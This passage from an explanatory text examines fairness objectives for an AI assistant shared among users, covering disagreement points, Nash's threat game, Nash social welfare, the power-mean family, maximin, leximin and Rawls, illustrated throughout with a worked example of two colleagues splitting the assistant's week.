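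In the main test, a network learned to solve an equation from fluid dynamics, with a separate loss for each of three regions. The first phase took about 36 of the 500 training steps on average. The final total loss was 1.15, compared with 1.22 for the best rival method, and the gap was larger at lower learning rates. These results support the optimiser as a whole, but they don't show that an equilibrium is a better fallback than the alternatives. In a smaller check with one random seed, switching phases earlier or later led to similar final losses, so the exact disagreement point may have mattered little.

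With three or more people, if the fallback is an equilibrium, some of them can also do better by leaving the group agreement together. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies compromise between distant agents that can't communicate but reason in similar ways. In one of his examples, three players acting alone get 5, 5 and 15. The first two could coordinate and get 8 each, which would leave the third with 5. No feasible outcome gives the third player 15 and the other two 8 each. So if the group's agreement must give everyone at least their equilibrium payoff, the first two do better by leaving together. Using the equilibrium as the fallback means assuming that people who reject the full agreement will act alone, when some of them may prefer a smaller agreement.

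### Nash's threat game

The fallbacks above are fixed before bargaining begins. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to people who can choose what happens if talks fail, and who may choose it to put pressure on each other. The game works as follows:

1. Each person commits to a threat, an action that they will carry out if there is no agreement.
2. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
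3. The two people bargain and reach the Nash solution for that point.
4. Knowing this in advance, each person chooses the threat that gives them the best final result, given the other's threat.

Nash modelled the third step as a game too, where both people state demands and get them if the demands are jointly feasible. Many pairs of demands are equilibria of that game. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes how Nash studied a sequence of smoothed versions of the game and took the limit of their equilibria, which selects his solution.

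In Treutlein's numerical example, player 1 chooses a row and gets the first number in each pair, while player 2 chooses a column and gets the second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Bottom | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

Bottom is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and Middle is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does. If each acts alone, they get (3, 3). With that as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is (4, 4), so each player gains 1.

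Player 2 can do better by threatening to play Right. Compared with Middle, carrying out the threat would lower player 2's payoff by only 1 but would take player 1 from 3 down to −3. The disagreement point becomes (−3, 2). From there, (4, 4) gives gains of 7 and 2, with a product of 14, and (2, 5) gives gains of 5 and 3, with a product of 15. A lottery with a 75% chance of (2, 5) and a 25% chance of (4, 4) gives the highest product, about 15.1, from gains of 5.5 and 2.75. The expected payoffs are (2.5, 4.75), so player 1 gets less than the 3 available when nobody cooperates, and player 2 never has to carry out the threat.

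Neither player wants to change threats. If player 1 threatened Top instead, the disagreement point would fall to (−4, 2) and player 1 would get only 2. If player 2 went back to threatening Middle, the agreement would return to (4, 4).

The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose Ben also has an assistant of his own, worth 1 to him. With d = (4, 1), Ana gets 23 hours of the shared assistant and Ben gets 17. If Ana manages the team's software and threatens to cancel Ben's licence, d becomes (4, 0) and she gets 28 hours.

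Nash also derived the threat point from axioms. One of them, as Treutlein reports it, is that taking away some of a person's options can't improve that person's result. The theory is a reasonable way to predict a negotiation between parties who can hurt each other and commit to doing so. Treutlein has reservations about using it more widely, because people often can't credibly commit to actions that would harm themselves, and because rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion.

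For a shared assistant, the second reservation seems decisive. The designer chooses the assistant's fallback, so the assistant can ignore threats, and users then gain nothing in the formula by making them. But it is hard to tell a threat from an ordinary refusal to cooperate. Ana may decline to share the assistant she pays for, but she shouldn't gain by cancelling Ben's. Treutlein notes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which default outcome has already been chosen.

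### Boundaries and rights

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, proposes finding this default by looking at what separates people, groups and states from their surroundings, such as skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall or a national border. He argues that bargaining theory is wrong to treat the default as a constant. It stays constant only if something protects it, because people can respond to what happens in a negotiation by changing one another's payoffs outside it. For example, someone who receives an unacceptable threat during a business deal might call the police instead of just going home.

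Critch suggests three questions for finding that protection. Does a strong physical boundary already exist? If not, does a social convention protect one? If not, would the parties have agreed to respect one before knowing which side of it they would be on? In most offices, a social convention would probably protect Ben's licence and files. Ana's threat to cancel the licence therefore doesn't count, and d stays at (4, 1). Her refusal to share her own assistant does count, because she is free to go home.

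This is the best answer to the problem of threats, but it doesn't settle who is entitled to the shared assistant. If Ana and Ben each paid half and each own half the hours, then d = (5, 2) and they have nothing to bargain over. If Ana paid for everything and owns all the hours, then d = (10, 0) and Ben gets nothing. Boundaries also protect existing advantages, including Ana's ability to buy a better alternative. A designer who objects to protecting those advantages has to either argue for a different distribution of rights or use the alternative only as a floor.

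Boundaries can also fail. In a comment on Critch's post, Vladimir Nesov suggests that when a bargain would violate boundaries, the parties move a step from trade towards conflict. They may then try to bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and the process can repeat. Colleagues with a common employer have someone who can stop this at the first step, but nations bargaining over a powerful AI system may not.

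Treutlein offers a fallback that excludes threats without relying on property. Each person gets the most they could secure alone if the others formed whatever groups they liked and acted efficiently for their own benefit, without doing harm for its own sake. In his three-player example, this changes the disagreement point from (5, 5, 15) to (5, 5, 5). He intended the fallback to keep groups together, but it doesn't always do so. The Nash solution from (5, 5, 5) is (7, 7, 11), and the first two players could still get 8 each by leaving.

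### Worst outcomes, and bargaining between moral theories

A designer with no information about outside options could measure each person's gain relative to the worst result the assistant might give them. For Ana and Ben, that is a week in which the assistant works only on the other's tasks, so d = (0, 0).

Deciding which bad outcomes to include is difficult. If the assistant can delete Ben's files, and this would be worth −4 or less to him, the Nash solution gives Ana the whole week. The assistant would then help a person less because it could do them great damage, even though nobody wanted the damage done. Counting only Pareto optimal outcomes avoids this, because pointlessly deleting files is not Pareto optimal.

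Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) reach this restriction by a different route in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They consider someone unsure which moral theory is true, and they treat the theories as bargainers. They raise each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in it, meaning how probable the person thinks it is. The theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore look for a disagreement point that leads to sensible decisions. They list each theory's worst outcome, a lottery in which each theory takes control with a probability equal to its credence, and options from outside the model such as doing nothing, but they don't settle on one.

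They do give a reason to prefer the worst Pareto optimal outcomes. In their example, a philanthropist named Abdullah is choosing between grant proposals and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers score 10 on both theories. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the first and 0 on the second, and eradicating a disease scores 15 and 9. A fourth proposal, for cruel and unpromising research on rats, scores −50 and 0.

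The fourth proposal, the rat research, should make no difference, since another option is better on both theories. If the credences are equal and the fallback is each theory's worst Pareto optimal outcome, then d = (10, 0) and the Nash solution chooses the disease programme. Including the rat research changes d to (−50, 0), which weakens the bargaining position of the theory that rates it lowest, and the solution switches to cash transfers.

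*A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* describes a simpler approximation. For an assistant, the designer would optimise for each person in turn and record the lowest result each person gets in any of those runs. This could take a lot of computation for a large group, since each person needs a separate optimisation.

The choice of fallback can matter more than the weights, even when the weights are very unequal. Suppose a person has 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and the theories rank two options in opposite ways. A formula in the paper implies that the 1% theory can win outright. If its own fallback is no better than losing, this happens when the 99% theory's fallback is below its worse option by more than 99 times the gap between its two options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the 99% theory then has a very weak bargaining position. A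 large group of users with a terrible fallback could lose in the same way.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that Nash bargaining is worse than the best version of a more standard approach, which rescales the theories to a common spread and then maximises their credence-weighted sum. One of their two main reasons is that the Nash product can be the same for splitting a charity budget as for tossing a coin for all of it. They doubt that people who want to split the budget would be equally happy with the coin toss.

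The second is that the answer depends on how someone groups decisions. Suppose two equally credible theories disagree about two choices, and each theory has much more at stake in a different one. If the choices are made separately, the Nash solution tosses a coin for each, which in their example gives both theories an average of 0. If the choices are made together, it follows each theory on the choice where that theory has more at stake, and both get 9.

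Both problems also affect a shared assistant, but the second is easier to handle. An assistant can plan Ana and Ben's whole week together and find trades between their tasks, whereas nobody can bargain over every moral decision of a lifetime at once. The rival approach does less well with users because it leaves every split of Ana and Ben's week tied, as rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 does.

### Unknown and unbeatable fallbacks

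Often nobody knows what the fallback is worth. Ben can't easily check how good Ana's alternative is, and she gains half an hour for every hour by which she overstates its value. She may even pay for an assistant she doesn't need to improve her fallback. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that players often treat their disagreement point strategically, because improving it strengthens their position. Using outside options only as a floor reduces this incentive, since claims below 5 don't increase Ana's share. The assistant could also estimate the value of alternatives from public prices instead of asking the users.

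If the uncertainty is genuine, averaging the possible values may be enough. Suppose Ana's alternative is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. Using the average, d = (2, 0), gives her 24 hours, which is also the average of the 20 and 28 hours she would get if the value were known. The two results match because Ana and Ben's feasible outcomes lie on a straight line, and they generally differ when the outcomes lie on a curve. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) studies the more extreme case in which two people have no definite disagreement point.

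Sometimes the fallback is known, but no agreement is better for everyone. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) calls such a bargaining problem infeasible and notes that game theorists usually assume it does not arise. Suppose Ana's own assistant is worth 6 to her and Ben's is worth 2 to him. To do as well with the shared assistant, Ana would need 24 hours and Ben would need 20, but only 40 are available. They should keep separate assistants unless one can pay the other to share.

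The formula also fails when just one person can't gain. If a colleague with no tasks joins Ana and Ben, that person's gain is always zero, so the product is zero for every policy and all policies tie. Treutlein's definition avoids this by multiplying only the gains of people who can benefit, while still requiring that nobody falls below their fallback.

Foglia and colleagues face a related problem during training, when some improvements over the fallback may be negative and so have no logarithm. They replace each improvement with a smooth function that is always positive, so the optimiser can keep running. With their settings, an improvement of zero counts as about 0.14. The fallback is then no longer guaranteed, because a large enough gain for one objective can compensate for pushing another below it. The result also depends on the units again, because the amount of smoothing is fixed.

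A real fallback also needs someone to enforce it, usually with a veto. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a single plan to put to a vote, and if anyone voted no, every group got its fallback payoff. In 12 games that GPT-4.1 played with two messaging set-ups, a majority vote let through 15 of the 24 offers, and each of those 15 left one group worse off. Requiring a unanimous vote let through only two offers, both of which benefited everyone.

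The veto protected people's fallbacks, but the groups often missed chances to improve on them. In 60 later games with Qwen3-Next-80B, two of the four available plans would have benefited everyone, so a random choice would have put one of them to the vote about half the time. The proposer did so in only 6 games, even though the representative at risk of a loss had always requested such a plan. Showing the proposer how many groups gained under each plan raised this to 31. The voters approved every offer that helped everyone, so the failures came from the proposals. An assistant that gives its users a veto also has to search for plans that benefit all of them, or they will often end up with the fallback.

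## What is Nash social welfare, and how does it sit between the sum and the minimum?

Machine learning researchers often leave the fallback out of the formula and multiply people's utilities directly, which gives Nash social welfare. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the geometric mean of everyone's utilities, (U₁ × U₂ × … × Uₙ)^(1/n). Taking the nth root keeps the score on the same scale as the utilities and doesn't change which policy is best. For Ana and Ben, the best split is again half and half, with a score of about 3.16.

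Maximizing Nash social welfare gives the Nash bargaining solution with everyone's fallback fixed at zero. Choosing where each person's utility scale starts therefore implicitly sets their fallback.

### The fallback hidden in the zero

Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten still doesn't change the best split. Fan and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because designers don't have to tune the relative scales of different people's rewards.

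Adding a constant to Ben's utilities, however, can change which split maximizes the product. Suppose the designer counts the medication reminders that Ben gets in any case, which add 5 to his utility at every x. The product is now 10x(9 − 4x), which keeps rising until x = 1, so the assistant spends the whole week on Ana's tasks. Ben's preferences between splits haven't changed, but moving from an even split to x = 1 now lowers his utility by only 29%, from 7 to 5, while Ana's doubles. The bargaining solution avoids this problem because the reminders would also add 5 to Ben's fallback utility, which is subtracted from his total.

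People also gain by understating how well off they are, just as they gain by overstating their fallback in the bargaining formula. Moulin notes in *Cardinal Welfarism* that when an arbitrator maximises the product of utilities, a person always benefits from raising the zero of their own utility scale.

Some problems have no natural zero for utility. Moulin's example is a facility that people along a street want close to home, where each person's utility is minus their distance to it. These utilities are never positive, so the product can't use them directly. One could subtract each distance from the length of the street, or measure how much closer the facility is than that person's worst location. The two choices can lead to quite different sites. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) suggests that when people start from very different levels, it may make more sense to count their gains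 or losses than their absolute utilities, which again measures utility relative to a fallback.

This difficulty is especially serious for language models, because a Bradley–Terry reward model predicts people's comparisons from the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to all of Ben's scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so his comparisons can't determine the zero, and a product of such scores means little until the designer chooses a baseline.

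If someone gets zero under every policy, every policy scores zero. The colleague with no tasks caused the same problem in the bargaining formula, and the solution is again to leave such a person out of the product.

### A family of objectives from the sum to the minimum

The sum, Nash social welfare and the minimum all belong to one family of formulas. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use it to score statements written for a group:

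W_α = [(U₁^(1−α) + … + Uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α is zero or more and measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula is the average utility, which ranks policies as the sum does. At α = 1 the exponent is undefined, but the formula approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1, so its value there is defined as the geometric mean, which is Nash social welfare. As α goes to infinity, the formula approaches the lowest utility in the group.

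A small gain for someone with utility u is weighted in proportion to u^(−α). If Ana has a utility of 10 and Ben has a utility of 2, a small gain for Ben counts the same as an equal gain for Ana at α = 0, five times as much at α = 1, and 25 times as much at α = 2.

Many researchers write the same family with p = 1 − α and call it the power mean or p-mean. *Optimal Voting* (2026) also includes values of p above 1, up to infinity. At infinity, the score is the highest utility in the group, and the paper treats this extreme largely as a model of unfairness.

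For Ana and Ben, the best split at any α above zero satisfies x/(1 − x) = 2.5^((1−α)/α), where 2.5 is the ratio of 10 to 4.

| α | p | Ana's share of the week (x) | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.14 | 1.14 | 8.29 |
| 1 (Nash) | 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.39 | 3.87 | 2.45 | 6.32 |
| ∞ (minimum) | −∞ | 0.29 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.71 |

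Ana loses 2.5 units of utility for each unit Ben gains, and α determines how far the assistant goes in making that trade. An hour spent on Ana's tasks produces more utility, which favours her, but she is also better off than Ben when they get equal hours, which favours him. The first consideration is stronger when α is below 1, so Ana gets more than half the week, and the second is stronger when α is above 1, so she gets less than half. At α = 1 the two cancel, which is why the split doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility.

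At every other value of α, the units matter. If Ben's utilities are ten times as large, maximizing the sum gives him the whole week, but he gets only a third of it at α = 2 and a fifth under the minimum. Moulin shows that, in general, exaggerating one's utility scale helps under the sum but hurts under the minimum.

Nash social welfare can also be seen as a weighted sum whose weights depend on each person's utility. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that at the best policy each person's weight is one divided by their utility, so Ana's is 1/5 and Ben's is 1/2. The weights have to change as the utilities do, because fixing them at these values in advance would give every split the same total, as happened with units of 5 and 2.

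Their experiments include a small grid world in which an agent can walk to any of three goals, each standing for a different objective. An agent trained to maximise the sum went to the nearest goal, while one trained on Nash social welfare divided its visits among all three. With Nash social welfare, the total return fell from 0.086 to 0.082, and an index of equality, which reaches 1 when every objective gets the same return, rose from 0.500 to 0.996. That is a loss of about 5% of the total, compared with 30% for Ana and Ben, so the loss depends heavily on the situation.

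### Where the family comes from

Moulin derives the family from three conditions, in addition to treating people alike and counting any gain as an improvement:

1. If a colleague gets the same utility from two policies, her level of utility shouldn't affect which of them is better. For a continuous ranking, this means that social welfare is a sum g(U₁) + … + g(Uₙ) for some increasing function g.
2. Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number shouldn't change the ranking. The only functions g that satisfy this are powers and the logarithm.
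3. Moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without changing the total or widening the gap, should never make things worse. This is the Pigou–Dalton principle. It excludes powers above 1, such as the sum of squares, which ranks (7, 0) above (5, 2).

This leaves the family with α of zero or more, and leximin as its limit. The conditions don't determine which α to use, and Moulin thinks the best choice depends on what utility measures.

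Suppose five people share a radio with five stations. Two of them each like a single station that nobody else likes. The other three are more flexible. Each likes two of the remaining three stations, and each of those stations has two fans. Maximizing the sum means never playing the first two people's stations. Maximizing the minimum lets everyone hear something they like two-sevenths of the time, or about 29%. Nash social welfare gives every station a fifth of the time, so the flexible people hear something they like 40% of the time and the others 20%. Moulin considers this a sensible compromise that rewards flexibility. A shared assistant faces the same choice when some of its tasks help two people at once.

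He reaches different conclusions when the stakes change. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he finds it compelling to choose the boat with the most people. If each station instead carries news from a different listener's hometown, he favours the egalitarian solution because the broadcasts meet a need. An objective between the sum and the minimum is therefore not automatically the fairest.

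### Four axioms that single out the product

A well-known argument for choosing α = 1 comes from Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura, who characterised Nash social welfare in 1979. They measured utility from an "origin", a state that is among the worst imaginable for everyone, so their zero had a definite meaning. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, extend their axioms to agents that act over many steps, and also study how quickly such agents can learn. A person's utility is the expected total of that person's rewards, which are never negative. A measure of social welfare has to satisfy four axioms:

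- Pareto optimality: if one policy is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it scores higher.
- Anonymity: swapping people's names doesn't change the score.
- Continuity: if a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two scores the same as it does. The mixture averages how often the two policies take each action in each state, because expected rewards are linear in these frequencies.
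- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio, for each person, of their utility under one policy to their utility under the other. Any other pair of policies with the same ratios must have the same ranking, even if people's rewards are different.

Mandal and Gan prove that if every state has at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies exactly as the product of utilities does.

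An example with two people shows why. Suppose three policies give Ana and Ben utilities of (5, 2), (3.16, 3.16) and (2, 5). Moving from the first outcome to the second multiplies Ana's utility by 0.63 and Ben's by 1.58, and so does moving from the second to the third. By the ratio axiom, the two steps are either both improvements, both changes for the worse, or both neutral. If both were improvements, (2, 5) would be better than (5, 2), but anonymity makes those two equally good. The same reasoning rules out two changes for the worse. Both steps are therefore neutral, and (5, 2) is exactly as good as the equal outcome with the same product. Pareto optimality ranks equal outcomes by their size, so the product ranks all outcomes.

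The minimum fails two of the axioms. It violates Pareto optimality because it gives (1, 1) and (1, 2) the same score. It also violates the ratio axiom, which Mandal and Gan show by comparing two policies that give two people average rewards of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.375). The first policy has the higher minimum. Multiplying the second person's rewards by four changes the outcomes to (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5), and the second policy then has the higher minimum, although the ratio between each person's rewards under the two policies is unchanged.

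The generalised Gini rule also fails the ratio axiom. It sorts people from worst off to best off and takes a weighted sum, with larger weights for those who are worse off. With strictly decreasing, positive weights, it satisfies the other three axioms. For Ana and Ben, it selects the same split as the minimum if the worse-off person's weight is 0.9 and the other's is 0.1, but gives Ana the whole week if the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The switch happens when the larger weight is 5/7, and no choice of weights singles out a split in between.

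The theorem depends almost entirely on the ratio axiom, since the sum also satisfies the other three axioms, as does W_α for any finite α if utilities are positive. The ratio axiom excludes the sum and the minimum by requiring that only ratios count, so an improvement from 1 to 2 for Ben must matter exactly as much as one from 100 to 200. This is much stronger than the requirement its name suggests, that third options must not affect a comparison, which the sum and the minimum already meet. Anyone who thinks that a person at 1 has a special claim to help, or that a gain of 100 is worth more than a gain of 1, has a reason to reject the axiom.

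The theorem is more persuasive as a conditional claim. If a designer can identify a meaningful zero for each person but can't compare their units, then Nash social welfare is the only acceptable measure. Moulin describes the sum as the reverse case, since it is the only one of these measures unaffected by changes to people's individual zeros. It needs comparable units but no zeros. Leximin needs neither, but the assistant must be able to tell who is worse off. The choice among the three therefore depends partly on which comparisons the assistant can make reliably.

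Traffic is a case where the condition is plausible. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) considers priority lanes on a congested highway, where nobody can objectively compare one driver's urgency with another's. Drivers bid tokens for the lane, the winners pay, and everyone shares the payments at the end of the day. Drivers therefore save their tokens for their own most urgent days. The scheme maximises Nash social welfare over the long run under what the paper calls natural conditions. Ana and Ben could bid for hours in the same way. Neither would gain by claiming to be busier than the other in general, but the assistant could still respond to each person's busiest weeks.

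### What everyone is guaranteed

Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest Nash social welfare gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy, provided that some policy gives everyone more than zero. Let π* be the policy with the largest product and π any other policy. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, so mixing a little of π into π* can't raise that sum. A small step of size t towards π changes the logarithm of person i's utility by about t(Uᵢ(π)/Uᵢ(π*) − 1). These changes can't add up to more than zero, so

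U₁(π)/U₁(π*) + … + Uₙ(π)/Uₙ(π*) ≤ n.

No term is negative, so none can exceed n. Each person therefore gets at least 1/n of the utility they would get under π. This holds for any policy π, not only the maximin one, so everyone gets at least 1/n of what they would get if the assistant worked only for them. Ana and Ben get exactly half of their best results, 5 out of 10 and 2 out of 4. Ben's 2 is also more than half of the 2.86 he would get under maximin.

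The inequality also means that if we switch from π* to any other policy, the average percentage change in people's utilities can't be positive. Engineers who divide network capacity call this property proportional fairness.

In a large group, a share of 1/n can be very small. Mandal and Gan construct a case in which the bound is tight. A ten-person version might have one action that gives everyone 0.01 and another that gives nine people 1 and the tenth almost nothing. The maximin policy always takes the first action. The Nash policy takes the second about 90% of the time, so nine people rise from 0.01 to about 0.9 and the tenth falls from 0.01 to 0.001. This looks reasonable if the tenth person has lost a trivial convenience and terrible if she has lost most of her medical care. The Nash policy is the same in both cases because changing the units of her utility doesn't affect which policy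 maximizes the product.

The guarantees are stronger when people divide goods for their own use. If the goods are divisible and each person's utility is the sum of the values of their portions, maximizing the product gives the same result as a market in which everyone starts with an equal budget. Nobody then prefers another person's bundle to their own. *FairDICE* describes reinforcement learning with Nash social welfare as a sequential version of the Eisenberg–Gale programme, the classical method for computing the outcome of such a market.

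With indivisible goods, no rule can always prevent envy. If two people want the only item, for example, whoever goes without it will envy the other. Maximizing the product still ensures that if one person envies another, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. These results apply fairly well to an assistant's hours. They are of little use for a shared thermostat or a meeting time, where everyone gets the same thing, but the 1/n guarantee covers those cases too.

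### Learning α, or offering a choice

A designer who doesn't want to choose α could try to infer it from earlier decisions. Suppose a manager has to choose between (5, 2) and (2.86, 2.86) for Ana and Ben. W_α for (5, 2) falls as α rises and reaches 2.86 at α = 2. If the manager prefers (5, 2), their α is below 2, and if they prefer the equal outcome, it is above 2. Further choices would narrow the range.

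In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues develop this idea for decision-makers who may also give people different weights. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, d, if the weights are known, and roughly as d log d if they are unknown. They tested their method using utilities that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved in allocating food donations, including donors, volunteers and recipients. They simulated the decisions from a known p and known weights, which let them check the answers.

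The method came closer to the true weights with more data and less noise. Its estimates of p from comparisons were less consistent when the true value was −1.62 (α = 2.62) than when it was 1.62. The researchers suggest that changing p makes less difference to the predictions when p is negative. α would therefore be hardest to determine for strongly egalitarian decision-makers, which is inconvenient for fairness research. The method also assumes that the utilities are known, and it can only recover the values behind past decisions, which may have been unfair.

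An assistant could also offer people several policies. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) construct a small set of policies such that, for every α from zero to infinity, at least one achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible score. Their algorithm finds the best policy for an objective close to the minimum, then moves towards the sum until that policy may no longer be good enough, adds a new one and continues. The number of policies needed grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, so the guarantee requires every reward to be above zero. The number doesn't depend on how many people there are.

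In their health-care example, staff with a limited budget decide which patients to contact. A set of three policies, built to achieve 60% of the best score at every α, affected age and education groups in visibly different ways. For Ana and Ben, the even split alone achieves at least 70% at every α. It falls to 70% at the two extremes, where it scores 3.5 against a best possible 5 on the average and 2 against a best possible 2.86 on the minimum. Choosing from a short list is probably easier for most people than choosing an exponent, but they still have to agree on one option.

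Sometimes the choice of α makes little difference. Bakker and colleagues had a language model write 16 candidate consensus statements for a group with different political opinions. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and they used W_α to choose which statement to show the group. They found no reliable difference between welfare functions in either the average or the lowest agreement. The candidates may have been too similar for the functions to select very different statements. A designer can easily check whether the choice of α matters by scoring the available policies at several values of α before asking anyone to choose one.

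## What does it mean to put the worst-off user first?

Maximin chooses the policy π that makes the lowest utility among the users, min(U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π)), as large as possible. It is the egalitarian end of a family of objectives that runs from the sum of the users' utilities to their minimum.

Whenever Ana or Ben is ahead, the assistant can raise the minimum by moving time to the other. The best split therefore satisfies 10x = 4(1 − x), which gives x = 2/7 and a value of about 2.86 for each of them. Ana receives about 11.5 hours and Ben about 28.5. Ben gets more of the week because he benefits less from each hour.

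Mandal and Gan note that most earlier work on fair reinforcement learning used either this rule or the generalised Gini rule, which softens it. They also cite work on access to maternal and child healthcare, in which researchers found that maximising the minimum gave better fairness guarantees.

### Ties and near-ties

When Ben has only 20 hours of useful work, his utility can't rise above 2. Every x from 0.2 to 0.5 then gives a minimum utility of 2, so maximin ranks all these splits equally. The split at x = 0.2 reserves 32 hours for Ben and wastes 12 that Ana could have used.

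Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest utility. Here that is Ana's, so it picks (5, 2). Leximin also works with the colleague who has no tasks. Her utility is zero under every policy, which makes the minimum zero too, so leximin compares the policies by the next-lowest utility.

Leximin never wastes hours that someone could use, but it gives the worst-off person absolute priority. Suppose Ben's second 20 hours are worth 0.02 to him instead of nothing. The splits no longer tie, and leximin keeps giving him time until Ana is nearly as badly off as he is. Her utility falls from 5 to about 2.01 in order to raise his from 2 to about 2.01. A 1% error in estimating the value of Ben's tasks could therefore reduce Ana's utility by 60%.

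The generalised Gini rule limits this priority. With utilities sorted from the lowest, U₍₁₎, to the highest, U₍ₙ₎, it maximises

w₁U₍₁₎ + w₂U₍₂₎ + … + wₙU₍ₙ₎,

where the weights add up to 1 and never increase along the list. Equal weights give the average, and w₁ = 1 gives maximin. For two people, the score equals their average utility minus a penalty proportional to the gap between them. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 times the gap.

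With those weights, the rule favors a change only if the worse-off person gains at least a ninth of what the better-off person loses. Ben's nearly worthless hours produce too small a gain, so the rule stays at (5, 2). But a small change in the weights can still make the rule jump between extremes, as it does in the original week.

### Who is worse off?

Maximin requires an interpersonal comparison of levels. The assistant has to determine whether Ana at 3 is better or worse off than Ben at 2, but not by how much. Squaring both people's utilities could change which option has the highest sum, but it wouldn't change which option maximin selects, because the same person would still be worse off in each option.

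Changing only one person's scale changes the result. If Ana's utility is written in units ten times smaller, it becomes 100x, and the equal point moves to x = 4/104. Her share of the week falls from 29% to about 4%, although her preferences haven't changed.

The split also depends on where zero is set on each user's utility scale. Counting Ben's medication reminders, which add 5 to his utility whatever the split, raises Ana's share to 64%. This might be a mistake or a sensible correction, depending on what "worst off" refers to. If it refers to people's whole lives, the reminders should count, and so should Ben's health, salary and friends. An assistant using this definition would have to assess how well its users' lives are going before dividing their hours. If "worst off" refers only to what the assistant provides, the designer needs a common starting point for measuring each user's benefit.

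One fix is to scale each person's utility from 0 at their worst policy to 1 at their best. Every split then gives the same sum, but the minimum is largest at x = 1/2. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, use the same scaling for the sum and accept that it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because a person's best and worst options affect the scale even if nobody would choose them. With a fallback of zero, scaled maximin is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for two people, so Ben loses hours when his list of tasks gets shorter. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extends that rule to larger groups with a leximin version that doesn't depend on units.

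Another fix is to equalise people's gains over the fallback. Kalai (1977) developed this approach in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* for gains in any fixed proportion, with equal gains as a special case. If Ana's own assistant is worth 4 to her and Ben has no alternative, the fallback is d = (4, 0), and setting Ana's gain equal to Ben's gives 10x − 4 = 4(1 − x). Then x = 4/7, and each gains about 1.71. Because the fallback is subtracted, the result no longer depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero, but it still depends on the scales' units.

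| What the assistant equalises | Ana's share in the original units | If her utility reads 100x | If Ben's reminders add 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 29% | 4% | 64% |
| Utility scaled from 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gain over the fallback, with Ana's own assistant available | 57% | 42% | 57% |

The proportions in Kalai's solution make the interpersonal comparison explicit. If a designer decides that 2.5 of Ana's units matter as much as one of Ben's, the assistant can keep Ana's gain at 2.5 times Ben's. If neither has a fallback, this splits the hours evenly. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) describes a divide in bargaining theory. Utilities are numbers with no concrete meaning in the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but they represent something real, such as willingness to pay, in the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions.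 Willingness to pay would give Ana and Ben a common unit, but it partly measures how much money they have.

With this comparison, equal gains can guarantee that no user loses when another has more work for the assistant, which leximin can't. In the week when Ben has 20 hours of work, suppose he finds 20 more. Leximin moves the outcome from (5, 2) to (2.86, 2.86), so Ana loses because Ben has more work. Under strictly equal gains from (0, 0), the outcome moves from (2, 2) to (2.86, 2.86), and both gain. However, Ana avoids a loss only because the assistant was leaving 12 hours idle before Ben found more work.

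### Rawls's argument

The best-known case for putting the worst-off first comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own class, talents, fortune or idea of a good life. He argues that they would first require equal basic rights, then allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefit everyone, particularly the least advantaged. He calls the requirement to benefit the least advantaged the difference principle.

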